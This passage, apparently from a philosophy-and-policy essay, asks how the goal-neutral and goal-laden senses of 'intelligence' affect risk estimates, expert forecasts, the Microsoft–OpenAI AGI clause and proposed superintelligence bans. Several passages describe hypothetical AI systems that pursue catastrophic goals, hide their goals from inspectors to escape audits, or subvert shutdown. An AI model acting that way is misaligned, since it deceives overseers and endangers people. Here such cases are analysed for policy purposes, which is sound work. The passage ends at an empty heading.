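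Marques argues that two people can disagree about whether a painting is beautiful without disagreeing about how to use the word "beautiful". In her example, they agree on the painting's formal features and may never have spoken to each other. She also cites experiments which suggest that "beautiful" depends on fairly stable standards, whereas the threshold for "tall" shifts with the immediate situation.

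Rast agrees with her conclusion but notes that it counts only against Sundell's stronger thesis. The 2013 paper claims that many evaluative disputes are metalinguistic, so a few exceptions would not refute it.

Both of Marques's points still apply to "intelligence". A company might want to call its product intelligent only to please investors, which, like the critic's infatuation, is the wrong kind of reason. A and B could argue with that company about the word without discussing what makes a goal worth pursuing. They could also use "intelligent" in the same way and still disagree about whether the machine has a reason to stop making paperclips, which is a dispute about value. Even if A and B are negotiating over the word, only their reasons can show whether they also disagree about values.

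### Which way the reasons run

Rast's own objection is that Plunkett and Sundell reverse the direction of justification. On their account, people argue over "torture" because of what follows from applying the word, such as condemnation and punishment. Rast replies that people normally condemn and punish an act because they have judged it to be torture. It would be a bad argument to say that waterboarding is torture because it ought to be punished. A better one would be that the US Justice Department's definition leaves out some features of torture as people ordinarily understand it, and that waterboarding has those features.

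Rast therefore distinguishes two kinds of meaning. A word's "core meaning" is the loose understanding that competent speakers share, and its "noumenal meaning" is what the word really means, or is supposed to capture about reality. For example, people once thought an atom was the smallest indivisible piece of matter, and they had to revise this when atoms turned out to be divisible. On this view, A and B share a rough idea of intelligence but disagree about what intelligence really is.

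If Rast is right, B should not deny that the machine is intelligent on the grounds that it doesn't deserve praise, and A should not call it intelligent on the grounds that the public ought to be frightened. Some critics of orthogonality already argue the way Rast recommends. Geudens, for instance, bases his case on what generality involves.

The two views are closer than they first appear. As Rast notes, Plunkett concedes that objective facts about the structure of reality might settle which concept people should use. Plunkett and Sundell's example of the tomato in the biology classroom also relies on such facts.

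"Intelligence" also differs from "atom" in a way that is a problem for Rast's view. Physicists who thought atoms were indivisible were wrong about what would happen in experiments, whereas A and B agree about everything the machine will do. Skill at reaching goals and good judgement about goals are both real abilities, and it is hard to see what further fact would show that only one of them is intelligence. Evidence that the two always develop together, as *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* might lead one to expect, would favour a broader concept, but A and B have stipulated a machine that has one without the other.

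### What legal arguments suggest

Some philosophers use legal disagreements to question whether metalinguistic negotiation produces a real conflict. Plunkett and Sundell take two people's different uses of "torture" as evidence that they have different concepts. But the two people probably also differ about the word's moral and legal role. By the same reasoning, they have different roles in mind, so there is no single question about which concept fills the role best.

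The same could be true of "intelligence", if A thinks the word should identify dangerous machines and B thinks it should identify machines whose judgement people can trust. Plunkett and Sundell could answer that A and B would then disagree about what the word should be used for.

Legal arguments also support the view that the two sides share a meaning. A lawyer who denies that waterboarding is torture will usually accept that statutes, precedents or a colleague's argument could prove them wrong. Lawyers also need the word to apply in the same way throughout a jurisdiction, since people could not follow a law that meant something different to each lawyer. It therefore seems charitable to assume that lawyers mean the same thing by "torture" unless there is strong evidence that they don't. "Athlete" requires less uniformity, because people can call horses athletes at a racecourse and leave them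 out of a list of sporting heroes without much trouble.

Some writers on intelligence are rather like these lawyers. Sternberg, like Legg and Hutter, appeals to what earlier definitions have in common, and seems to be refining an idea he thinks other people share. Two psychologists who argue about whether adaptation is part of intelligence may therefore be using the word in the same sense and contradicting each other.

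## What a change of definition does to an assessment of risk

Changing the definition of "intelligent" does not change what the paperclip maximizer will do. People who assess the risk from a machine want to know what it can do, what it will try to do and who could stop it. The two people arguing over whether the paperclip maximizer is intelligent already agree on all of that, so they should also agree on how dangerous it is.

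### Why the total risk should stay the same

The same is true when the assessment contains numbers. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody will build a machine that can out-plan any government, and a 25% chance that such a machine, if built, will have a terrible goal and keep it. The analyst's estimate of the risk that both will happen is then 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%.

The analyst calls any machine this capable "superintelligent". A colleague accepts all of these estimates but uses the strongest goal-laden sense, in which nothing with a terrible goal is superintelligent. The colleague therefore puts the chance of superintelligence at only 15%, and the chance that a superintelligence has a terrible goal at zero. But the total risk is still 5%, because the colleague's definition doesn't change the chance of an equally capable machine with a terrible goal, only what that machine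 is called.

The analyst and the colleague could replace "superintelligent" in their reports with descriptions of the machines and end up with the same document. This is the strongest reason to call the dispute merely verbal, at least for someone who only wants to estimate a risk.

The total stays the same only if the colleague also counts the powerful machines that the colleague's definition excludes from "superintelligence". Someone who hears that a superintelligence could not have a terrible goal, and concludes that no powerful machine will have one, has cut the estimate from 5% to zero without learning anything about machines. Someone else might mix the two definitions by multiplying the colleague's 15% chance of superintelligence by the analyst's one-in-four chance of a terrible goal. This gives 3.75%, which is too low and is not what either the analyst or the colleague believes.

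A pollster could make a similar mistake by asking people how likely a superintelligent machine would be to have a terrible goal and averaging their answers. The analyst would say 25% and the colleague 0%. They agree about every machine that anyone might build, even though their average, 12.5%, looks like a compromise between a pessimist and an optimist. Multiplying that average by the analyst's 20% gives a risk of 2.5%, half the 5% they both accept.

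### Inferences people draw from the word

Few people do this arithmetic when they read that a system is or isn't superintelligent. They are more likely to draw a quick conclusion about what to expect from it. Suppose a minister reads in a report that a new system "is not superintelligent" and infers that it couldn't outwit the ministry's security staff. The report uses the word in the goal-laden sense, so the sentence means only that the system never questions its instructions. The sentence is true in that sense, but the minister's conclusion may be badly wrong. A hospital could make the opposite mistake if it read that a system was superintelligent, in the goal-neutral sense, and let it decide which patients should come first.

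Müller and Cannon think the standard argument for a risk of human extinction depends on a similar slip. In their view, "intelligence" in the premise about superintelligent AI escaping human control means general intelligence like that of humans, only much greater. In the other premise, the orthogonality thesis, it has the goal-neutral sense, which they call instrumental intelligence. If the word changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. They also doubt that any single meaning would make both premises true. They imagine a Go program so capable that it considers robbing a bank to bribe its opponent. A program that can think so far outside the game, they argue, should also be able to realize that some things matter more than winning at Go. They still expect that AI with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

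Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because all the reasoning that makes such a machine dangerous serves its goal. He distinguishes being able to consider a claim from coming to accept it. The Go program could consider whether killing all humans would be bad, but if "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", it could correctly conclude that the answer is no. He concedes that his reasoning would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then have to act on. He is sceptical of this combination but thinks it deserves some probability. An analyst who gave it a 30% chance, and assumed that the moral truth would protect humans, would reduce a risk of 5% to 3.5%, but could not use a definition of "intelligence" to check whether 30% was the right figure.

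### Rules that contain the word

The minister could correct the mistake by asking the author what "superintelligent" meant. A rule is harder to correct, because officials may have to follow its wording even when they know what a system can do. Actual laws and contracts have further complications, but an invented example is enough to show how the choice of definition can change the risk.

Suppose a country has three AI systems. System A is highly capable and never questions its goals, and it has a 4% chance of causing serious harm in any year. System B is just as capable but revises bad goals, and its yearly risk is 1%. System C is weak, with a risk of 0.1%. The three risks add up to 5.1 percentage points. (The chance that at least one system causes harm is slightly lower, about 5.06% if the risks are independent, because two of them could cause harm in the same year.)

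Suppose a rule requires inspectors to audit every "superintelligent" system. Under the goal-neutral definition, they must audit Systems A and B, which together account for 5 of the 5.1 points, or 98% of the summed risk. Under the goal-laden definition, they must audit only System B, which accounts for 20%. System A escapes the audit because it never reconsiders its goals, which is also what makes it more dangerous than System B.

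A different rule might allow "superintelligent" systems to act without human approval. Under the goal-neutral sense, both System A and System B could then do so, while under the goal-laden sense only System B could. Which definition is safer therefore depends on whether the rule restricts "superintelligent" systems or gives them more freedom.

To see how much difference this could make, suppose that an audit halves a system's risk and that freedom from human approval doubles it. Without either rule, the total is 5.1 points. With one rule in force, the totals are:

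| Rule for "superintelligent" systems | Total in the goal-neutral sense | Total in the goal-laden sense |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors audit them | 2 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 2.6 | 4 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 4.6 |
| They act without human approval | 8 + 2 + 0.1 = 10.1 | 4 + 2 + 0.1 = 6.1 |

Other numbers would change the size of the difference but not its direction. Every system that counts as superintelligent in the goal-laden sense also counts in the goal-neutral sense, so a rule that uses the goal-neutral sense never covers fewer systems. Wider coverage lowers or raises the risk depending on whether the rule makes systems safer or more dangerous. The totals leave out the cost of the audits and any good a system might do with more freedom.

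The country could also have both rules at once. If both used the same sense, the total would be 5.1, as if there were no rules, because the audits and the extra freedom would cancel out for Systems A and B under the goal-neutral sense, and for System B alone under the goal-laden sense. If the country used the goal-neutral sense to decide which systems to audit and the goal-laden sense to decide which to free, the total would fall to 2 + 1 + 0.1 = 3.1. Swapping the senses would raise it to 8 + 1 + 0.1 = 9.1. In this example, a legislature that required one definition throughout its laws would rule out both the highest total and the lowest.

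The figures so far hold only if inspectors can tell System A from System B. That may be hard, since a machine can write well about values without holding them. Suppose System A has a one-in-four chance of passing as a system that revises bad goals. If inspectors use the goal-laden sense to choose which systems to exempt from audit, System A's expected risk rises from 4 to 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5, and the total rises from 6.1 to 7.1. But if they use it to choose which systems to audit, the same mistake lowers the total from 4.6 to 4.1, because they sometimes audit System A. To avoid an audit, the owner of System A would want it to seem able to revise bad goals under the first rule and unable to under the second.

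The example also assumes that humans are safer when a system revises its goals, which may not be true even if the new goals are morally better. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that supposes only the balance of pleasure over pain matters morally. A machine that acted on this would have a reason to turn as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are far from the best way to do that, so the machine would kill everyone. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way. If reflection might lead System B to such a goal, and this raised its yearly risk to 6%, an audit rule that used the goal-laden sense of "intelligence" would cover 59% of the summed risk instead of 20%. But a rule that freed systems that are intelligent in that sense would free the most dangerous of the three.

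### How wording changes experts' forecasts

Even experts can give very different answers when a question describes what seems to be the same event in different words. The best-known example comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016, most recently in 2024. AI Impacts' short announcement *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the respondents' views as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought" but gives no dates.

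*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 wave of the survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part. One question asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Another asked about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both questions included an instruction to consider only feasibility, not adoption. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

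A job can be thought of as a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, or be close to it. But the respondents put the two milestones decades apart in 2023, as earlier respondents had in 2016 and 2022:

| Survey | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
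| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

A gap this large could easily change how urgent a risk seems. Suppose a planner assumes a 5% chance of catastrophe once machines can outperform people at everything. The planner would calculate a 2.5% risk by 2047 from the 2023 answers about tasks, but the same risk only by 2116 from the answers about occupations.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. If the two definitions describe the same event, it looks like a framing effect, a change in people's answers caused by how a question is presented. But respondents may have thought of tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the researchers did. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents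 estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated and estimate when that would happen.

That last step may matter a good deal, because full automation cannot come before any particular job is automated. Respondents who had just dated one of the hardest jobs had already ruled out every earlier year for full automation. Respondents who answered the question about tasks did not take this step. The gap may therefore come more from what people had just been thinking about than from the definitions.

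The survey also contains a better-controlled test, in which the definition stayed the same. AI Impacts randomly divided respondents into two groups. One group gave the number of years until the chance of reaching a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90%. The other estimated the chance of reaching it within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence in 17 years, and the second group's implied 34 years. Both groups were asked about the same milestone, so neither the word "intelligence" nor its definition can explain why the second figure was twice the first.

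Even the direction of change in expert forecasts can depend on the wording. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation moved 28 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a consistent shift towards earlier estimates in expert surveys. It cites a survey that found a roughly 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by the middle of the century, followed by the 2061 figure from 2016 and the 2047 figure from 2023. Only the last step is clearly a move to an earlier date, and the figures for full automation would have shown a different pattern.

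One response is to combine the two sets of answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* puts the chance that it will be feasible to automate "all tasks or occupations" at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, and recommends reporting a range rather than a single year. Combining the answers makes sense if tasks and occupations are two ways of describing one event. If respondents had two events in mind, the combined forecast describes neither of them, like the 12.5% average in the invented poll.

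These dates are useful as evidence about wording, but they are out of date as forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of progress and finds that progress was faster than AI experts expected. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They use the term roughly to mean that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Part of the 20-year gap between 2027 and 2047 could come from the definitions rather than from faster expected progress, since a machine could replace AI researchers before it could do every task.

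Different wording doesn't always produce very different answers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the 2023 respondents answered several versions of a question about whether advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. One version covered only the next hundred years, and another used the broader phrase "extremely bad outcomes". The median answer was 5% for every version except one, where it was 10%. The share of respondents who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51%. These differences are much less dramatic than a gap of 69 years, though a factor of two can matter to a government deciding how much to spend on safety.

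None of these comparisons is between the goal-neutral and goal-laden senses of "intelligence". High-level machine intelligence and full automation are both defined by how well and how cheaply machines can work. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would satisfy both definitions if it could do every job better and more cheaply than people. The survey also can't show the effect of the label "intelligence" by itself, because the two questions differ in their names, definitions and instructions.

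An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers could give everyone the same description of a machine that plans brilliantly and never questions its goal, but call it "superintelligent" for one randomly chosen group and "highly capable" for another. They would then ask both groups whether the machine should need human approval before it acts. If the first group were more likely to say yes, "superintelligent" would be serving as a warning, and if they were less likely, as a recommendation.

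The researchers could then give some participants a goal-neutral definition and others a goal-laden one, to see whether a definition cancels the effect of the label. They would also need to know how participants understood the question. AI Impacts tests its survey questions by asking people to think aloud about what each one means. The same method could show whether someone who hears "superintelligent" pictures a brilliant planner or a wise one.

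## What a change of definition does to funding, contracts and law

The rules in the three-system example are imaginary, but companies and legislators have tied real money and proposed penalties to terms that contain the word "intelligence". Their definitions mostly concern how much a system can do, or over how wide a range, and not whether its goals are good. They can't settle the argument between A and B, but they show how much can depend on a definition, because a contract or statute states what happens when the term applies.

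### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows that phrase through seven years of company statements. Willison points out that an agreement that depends on when AGI arrives needs a fairly concrete definition of AGI.

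The contract became public years later, as an exhibit in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI had published almost the same words in its 2018 charter, so one of the parties had in effect supplied the definition.

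OpenAI also decided when the definition applied. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes an earlier page from OpenAI's website, which gave the board of OpenAI's non-profit the final say on when the company had attained AGI. Neither Microsoft's licences to OpenAI's intellectual property (IP) nor its other commercial terms covered such a system. Microsoft therefore had no right to a system that the board judged to be AGI, even if it was only slightly more capable than one Microsoft could build products on.

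OpenAI stood to gain from an easy standard for AGI and Microsoft from a hard one. According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. As the models improved, the same wording came to govern something much more valuable.

They were also hard to apply. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks how anyone could measure whether a system outperforms people at valuable work before companies have put it to use, or while legal and ethical worries slow its adoption. The economic value of many jobs is also hard to define. Even an honest board with no stake in the answer could have struggled with these questions.

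In December 2024 The Information reported a different definition, based on documents OpenAI had given investors. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder describes this as an addition to the older requirement about valuable work, not a replacement. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The new requirement moved AGI, as the contract defined it, years further away without any new discovery about machines.

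Profit is a strange measure of intelligence, since a modest system with an enormous number of paying users might generate $100 billion, while a far more capable one might not if competitors offered something similar for less. A profit threshold makes more sense as a condition for ending a commercial agreement, because reaching it would let the early investors collect everything they were owed. The parties needed a word to mark when Microsoft's rights would end, a purpose Plunkett and Sundell would call the word's functional role, and they chose a meaning that suited it. Unlike Oscar and Callie, the companies discussed the definition openly and wrote it down, so they were doing conceptual ethics but not by metalinguistic negotiation.

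Neither definition restricts the system's goals. A system whose only goal was to make paperclips could satisfy both if it did most jobs better than people and earned $100 billion.

It is less clear how much Microsoft would have lost under the clause. A source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. But another article in the same publication describes a decision by OpenAI's board as the one risk to Microsoft's access during that period. The contract was still confidential, so outsiders could not tell which account was right.

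### From an expert panel to fixed dates

The companies revised their agreement in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, which took the final decision away from the party that would gain most from it. (Microsoft's own interests were mixed. It held about 27% of OpenAI's new corporation, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, so some of whatever OpenAI saved by declaring AGI would have come back to Microsoft as a shareholder.)

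An expert panel can remove bias, but it still needs a definition, because two experts who meant different things by "AGI" could accept the same test results and vote differently. Microsoft's announcement didn't include a definition or explain how the companies would choose the experts. In February, OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement with Microsoft to reassure people that OpenAI's new investors had not altered the partnership. The companies said only that the contractual definition and the process for applying it remained the same.

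Meanwhile, the heads of both companies were disparaging the term. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reports that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months before the October agreement, and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had been dismissive of companies that award themselves an AGI milestone. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, preferred the goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would "define what that means" when the time came. A term that is useless for describing research can still work in a contract, as long as both sides accept the procedure for applying it, though The Decoder finds it ironic that deals worth billions could depend on a supposedly useless term.

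In April 2026 the companies replaced most of the conditions that mentioned AGI. Microsoft (2026) lists the new terms, which can be compared with those of six months earlier:

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | Until AGI | Ended; OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider |
| Licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
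| Rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total |

To estimate what the last row could be worth, suppose OpenAI's revenue were $50 billion a year, an invented figure. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts OpenAI's payments at 20% of revenue, so Microsoft would receive $10 billion a year. Suppose also that a system would meet an easy definition of AGI at the end of 2027 and a hard one at the end of 2030. The choice between those definitions would have been worth 3 × $10 billion = $30 billion under the October terms, ignoring the details of when payments fell due, but would be worth nothing under the April terms.

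The April announcement never mentions AGI. It describes the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. That is a reasonable inference for the payments and for exclusivity. It is less certain for the confidential research methods, which the announcement leaves out, so the term may still have contractual force there.

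OpenAI is not known to have declared AGI under the contract, so the clause may never have directly affected any payments. It mattered because of what each side could threaten or fear. The companies also changed many other terms in April, so outsiders can't tell how much either of them gave up to remove this one.

Five months later, OpenAI's president said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. The remark had no apparent effect on what OpenAI owed Microsoft. Under the October terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel.

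The amendment resembles Chalmers's method of elimination. The companies stopped using a word they might have fought over and agreed on what they wanted from it: years, payments and the right to sell through other clouds. This worked because they could express nearly everything that mattered to them in those terms.

The move to a date did give up a protection. The original clause kept the most powerful technology out of a commercial licence and under the control of a non-profit's board, whenever that technology arrived. A date can't do this, because it doesn't depend on what a system can do. The companies had already given up much of this protection in October 2025, when they extended Microsoft's licence to models made after AGI. A future agreement meant to protect the public, and not just divide revenue, would need some description of the systems that worried its drafters, even if it avoided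 the word "intelligence".

### Bills that define "superintelligence"

Legislators who want to ban dangerous machines have to describe them, because a date alone wouldn't identify what is banned. The Congressional Research Service reported in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (June 2025) that the United States had enacted no federal law that granted broad powers over AI or prohibited it. Bills show which definitions their sponsors want, but they have no legal force until they become law.

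On September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes the bill as "forthcoming", so later drafts may change the definition in the sponsors' summary.

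*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, counts a system as superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. A system also qualifies if it has the capabilities needed to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

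The first condition is much easier to meet than what most writers on orthogonality mean by "superintelligence", which is usually an ability far beyond any human's. Here a system need only match people, and only over a broad range of tasks, so it might still fail at things most children can do. Anyone who said that a system met the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter would find it hard to deny that it was a superintelligence under this proposal. A company with a commercial reason to announce AGI could then have a legal reason not to, since the proposed penalties include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and, for companies, what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

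The second condition concerns power, and it also applies regardless of a machine's goals. A machine qualifies if it *could* disempower humanity, even if its goals would never lead it to do so. The ban would therefore treat a paperclip maximizer the same as an equally capable machine with admirable goals. Someone who thinks a wise superintelligence would be humanity's best protection could reasonably object. The sponsors could answer that regulators can test a machine's abilities more easily than its ultimate goals, especially if it has a reason to hide those goals.

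If a court gave "superintelligence" B's meaning, the ban would not cover a system that planned to turn the world into paperclips, which is the kind of system that most needs banning. A company's lawyers could argue that the plan itself showed their client's system was not superintelligent. The definition in the summary rules out that argument.

An earlier Senate bill uses the word for a different purpose. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, anyone who deployed an "advanced AI system" without complying with a federal testing programme would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The programme would have to assess "artificial superintelligence", which the bill defines partly by the ability to operate autonomously for long periods. The government would also develop containment protocols and consider options for the most extreme cases, including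 nationalization. A narrow reading of "superintelligence" would not change the fine, which depends on the term "advanced AI system", but it could still cause harm by leading officials to study the wrong systems.

Definitions of plain "artificial intelligence" cover much more. *The Great American AI Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft from June 2026, defines AI to include any artificial system that performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that learns from experience and improves when exposed to data. A simple spam filter that learns which messages people delete could qualify.

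The draft shares this wording with a definition in the US defence authorization act for 2019. One part of the 2019 definition covers systems "designed to act rationally", such as a software agent that achieves goals by perceiving, planning, reasoning and acting. This is close to Bostrom's sense of "intelligence", since a system can meet the definition whatever its goals are.

### Laws that count computation

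Two of the best-known AI laws use the amount of computation in training, not a definition of intelligence or superintelligence, to identify the models subject to their strictest duties. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers machine-based systems that infer how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions "for explicit or implicit objectives", whatever those objectives are. To identify the most capable general-purpose models, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). California's SB 53, a 2025 law on safety and transparency at AI developers, applies to "frontier" models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

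The second threshold is ten times the first, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would meet the European presumption but would not be a frontier model in California. Neither classification requires a decision about what intelligence is. Developers can estimate the number of operations before training begins, but they could hardly predict then whether OpenAI's board or a panel of experts would call the result AGI.

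Microsoft and OpenAI used the same device in October 2025. They agreed that if Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. The companies set these limits well above what developers then used to train leading models. This gave them something to measure before any system had been declared AGI.

Computation is only a stand-in for what the law is meant to control. A model trained by a more efficient method may be far more capable without crossing the threshold, while a badly trained model may cross it and be fairly harmless. The European Act partly allows for this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold and letting developers argue that a model above it does not pose a systemic risk. Both procedures bring back judgements about capability, but officials can make them without deciding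 what intelligence is.

The amount of computation used to train a model indicates even less about its goals, since two models trained with the same amount could have opposite goals. Lawmakers who worry about a machine's goals have to deal with them separately. Sanders and Casar do this by asking the proposed regulator to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Regulators could test whether a system resists being switched off without first agreeing on whether a truly intelligent system would resist.

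None of these texts uses a goal-laden sense of "intelligence". This doesn't show that lawmakers accept the orthogonality thesis, because all the bills and laws impose duties or prohibitions, and a goal-laden sense would exempt machines like System A from them. A law that gave machines more freedom, for instance by letting them approve medical treatment without a doctor, would be a better test of lawmakers' views. Even then, lawmakers could ask for judgement as well as skill by listing the kinds of judgement they wanted, without defining "intelligence".

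### Research money and the benefits of ambiguity

Contracts and statutes work best when everyone knows what their terms mean, but leaving the meaning open can help in advertising and fundraising. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) argues that AI researchers and companies benefit from words with two related meanings, one familiar and impressive and the other narrow and technical.

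Many words are polysemous, which means they have several related meanings, and this is usually harmless. LaCroix and colleagues call polysemy strategic when speakers or institutions benefit from keeping more than one meaning in use. They are mainly concerned with a version they call "glosslighting", in which someone uses a technical term that evokes its familiar meaning, and can claim to have meant the technical one if challenged.

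One example LaCroix and colleagues give is "reasoning". An influential paper by Wei and colleagues showed that language models solve more problems if they first produce intermediate steps. The paper left open whether the models were "actually" reasoning, but its title says that the technique "elicits reasoning". A reader who saw only the title would conclude that machines reason, and a critic who objected could be referred to the caveat. "Agent" is similarly ambiguous. In everyday speech it suggests someone who forms intentions and may be responsible for the results, but in technical use it can mean just a program that maps inputs to outputs. LaCroix and colleagues accept that the technical use has a long and legitimate history, and object only to shifting between the two meanings.

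This is nearly the reverse of a metalinguistic negotiation. A and B each want one meaning of "intelligent" to prevail, whereas a glosslighter benefits most if neither does. Suppose a company sells a "superintelligent adviser". Customers may understand the word in B's sense and think the machine is wise about what they should want. If it then gives them brilliant help with a ruinous plan, the company can reply that it meant the word in A's sense, and claimed only that the machine was good at achieving the goals people gave it.

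LaCroix and colleagues think nobody has to intend this, as long as the misunderstanding is foreseeable and institutions reward the people who benefit from it. They therefore don't have to guess at motives, but their argument depends on those rewards existing, and their evidence for them is weaker.

John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955, partly to attract attention and funding for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College and partly to distinguish his approach from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. This is good evidence that a founder of the field chose the word with money in mind. It doesn't show that the word brought in the money, since a funder might have paid for the same people and ideas under a duller name.

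They also cite Tully and colleagues, who found that people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it. The researchers suggested that companies might benefit from marketing to these people, and that explaining the technology could make it less appealing. The finding fits the theory, but it concerns what consumers know about AI, not the effect of any particular word, let alone the decisions of people who award research grants.

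LaCroix and colleagues make the broader claims that evocative terms shape what can be funded and published, and that venture capital actively rewards them. They support these claims with examples and earlier commentary but don't measure the effect. The influence could also run the other way, with researchers adopting a fashionable word such as "agentic" because money is already going to that kind of work, perhaps simply because the systems have become useful. To separate the two explanations, one could send reviewers the same grant proposal with "agent" in some copies and "program that calls a language model in a loop" in the others, and compare the scores.

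A definition's effect on a benchmark is easier to trace. ARC Prize's games come without instructions because the organization ties AGI to efficient learning. A benchmark based on Geudens's normative generality would have to test whether a system could recognize that a game was not worth winning. Developers who competed on that benchmark would have a reason to work on a different ability, but the design of a test can't show how much money or effort would follow.

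LaCroix and colleagues extend their criticism to fears about superintelligence. In their view, words that make software sound human encourage both utopian and catastrophic stories, and the "end-goal" of both is to generate hype and accumulate capital. This is hard to reconcile with their own point that glosslighting need not be intentional. It also describes Bostrom and Armstrong poorly, since their arguments don't depend on a machine resembling a person and would be just as strong without the word "intelligent". The word alone may well frighten some readers, but that is not a reason to reject the arguments.

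Most examples of glosslighting concern what systems can do, but "alignment" concerns what they aim at. In public discussion, the word suggests that a system is in moral harmony with human values. Developers usually use it for something narrower, such as training a model on people's preferences between pairs of answers. A company that calls its model "aligned" can therefore give the impression that the model has good goals, when its tests show only that people liked the answers. This ambiguity bears directly on the dispute between A and B, though the word at issue isn't "intelligence". People could trust a system whose goals nobody has checked, either because they believe an intelligent machine would choose good goals or because they believe an "aligned" one already has them.

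LaCroix and colleagues recommend plainer language, and they quote a stricter proposal that the AI researcher Drew McDermott made in the 1970s. McDermott complained that programmers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and then believed that the programs understood. He suggested using a meaningless label such as G0034 instead, to see whether the programmer could still convince anyone that the code understood anything. Chalmers's method of elimination, which came decades later, uses the same idea. Such labels would work well in a laboratory, but a legislature that wanted to ban G0034 would have to explain what it was in words that officials, judges and companies all understood in roughly the same way.

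## Which sense of "intelligence" serves better

If A and B accept that they are arguing about how to use the word "intelligent", they still need a way to decide whose proposal is better. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of task explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that does a particular job. He thought one should ask whether the replacement was satisfactory, and more satisfactory than its rivals. In his view, it made little sense to ask whether it was right or wrong.

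### Standards for choosing a concept

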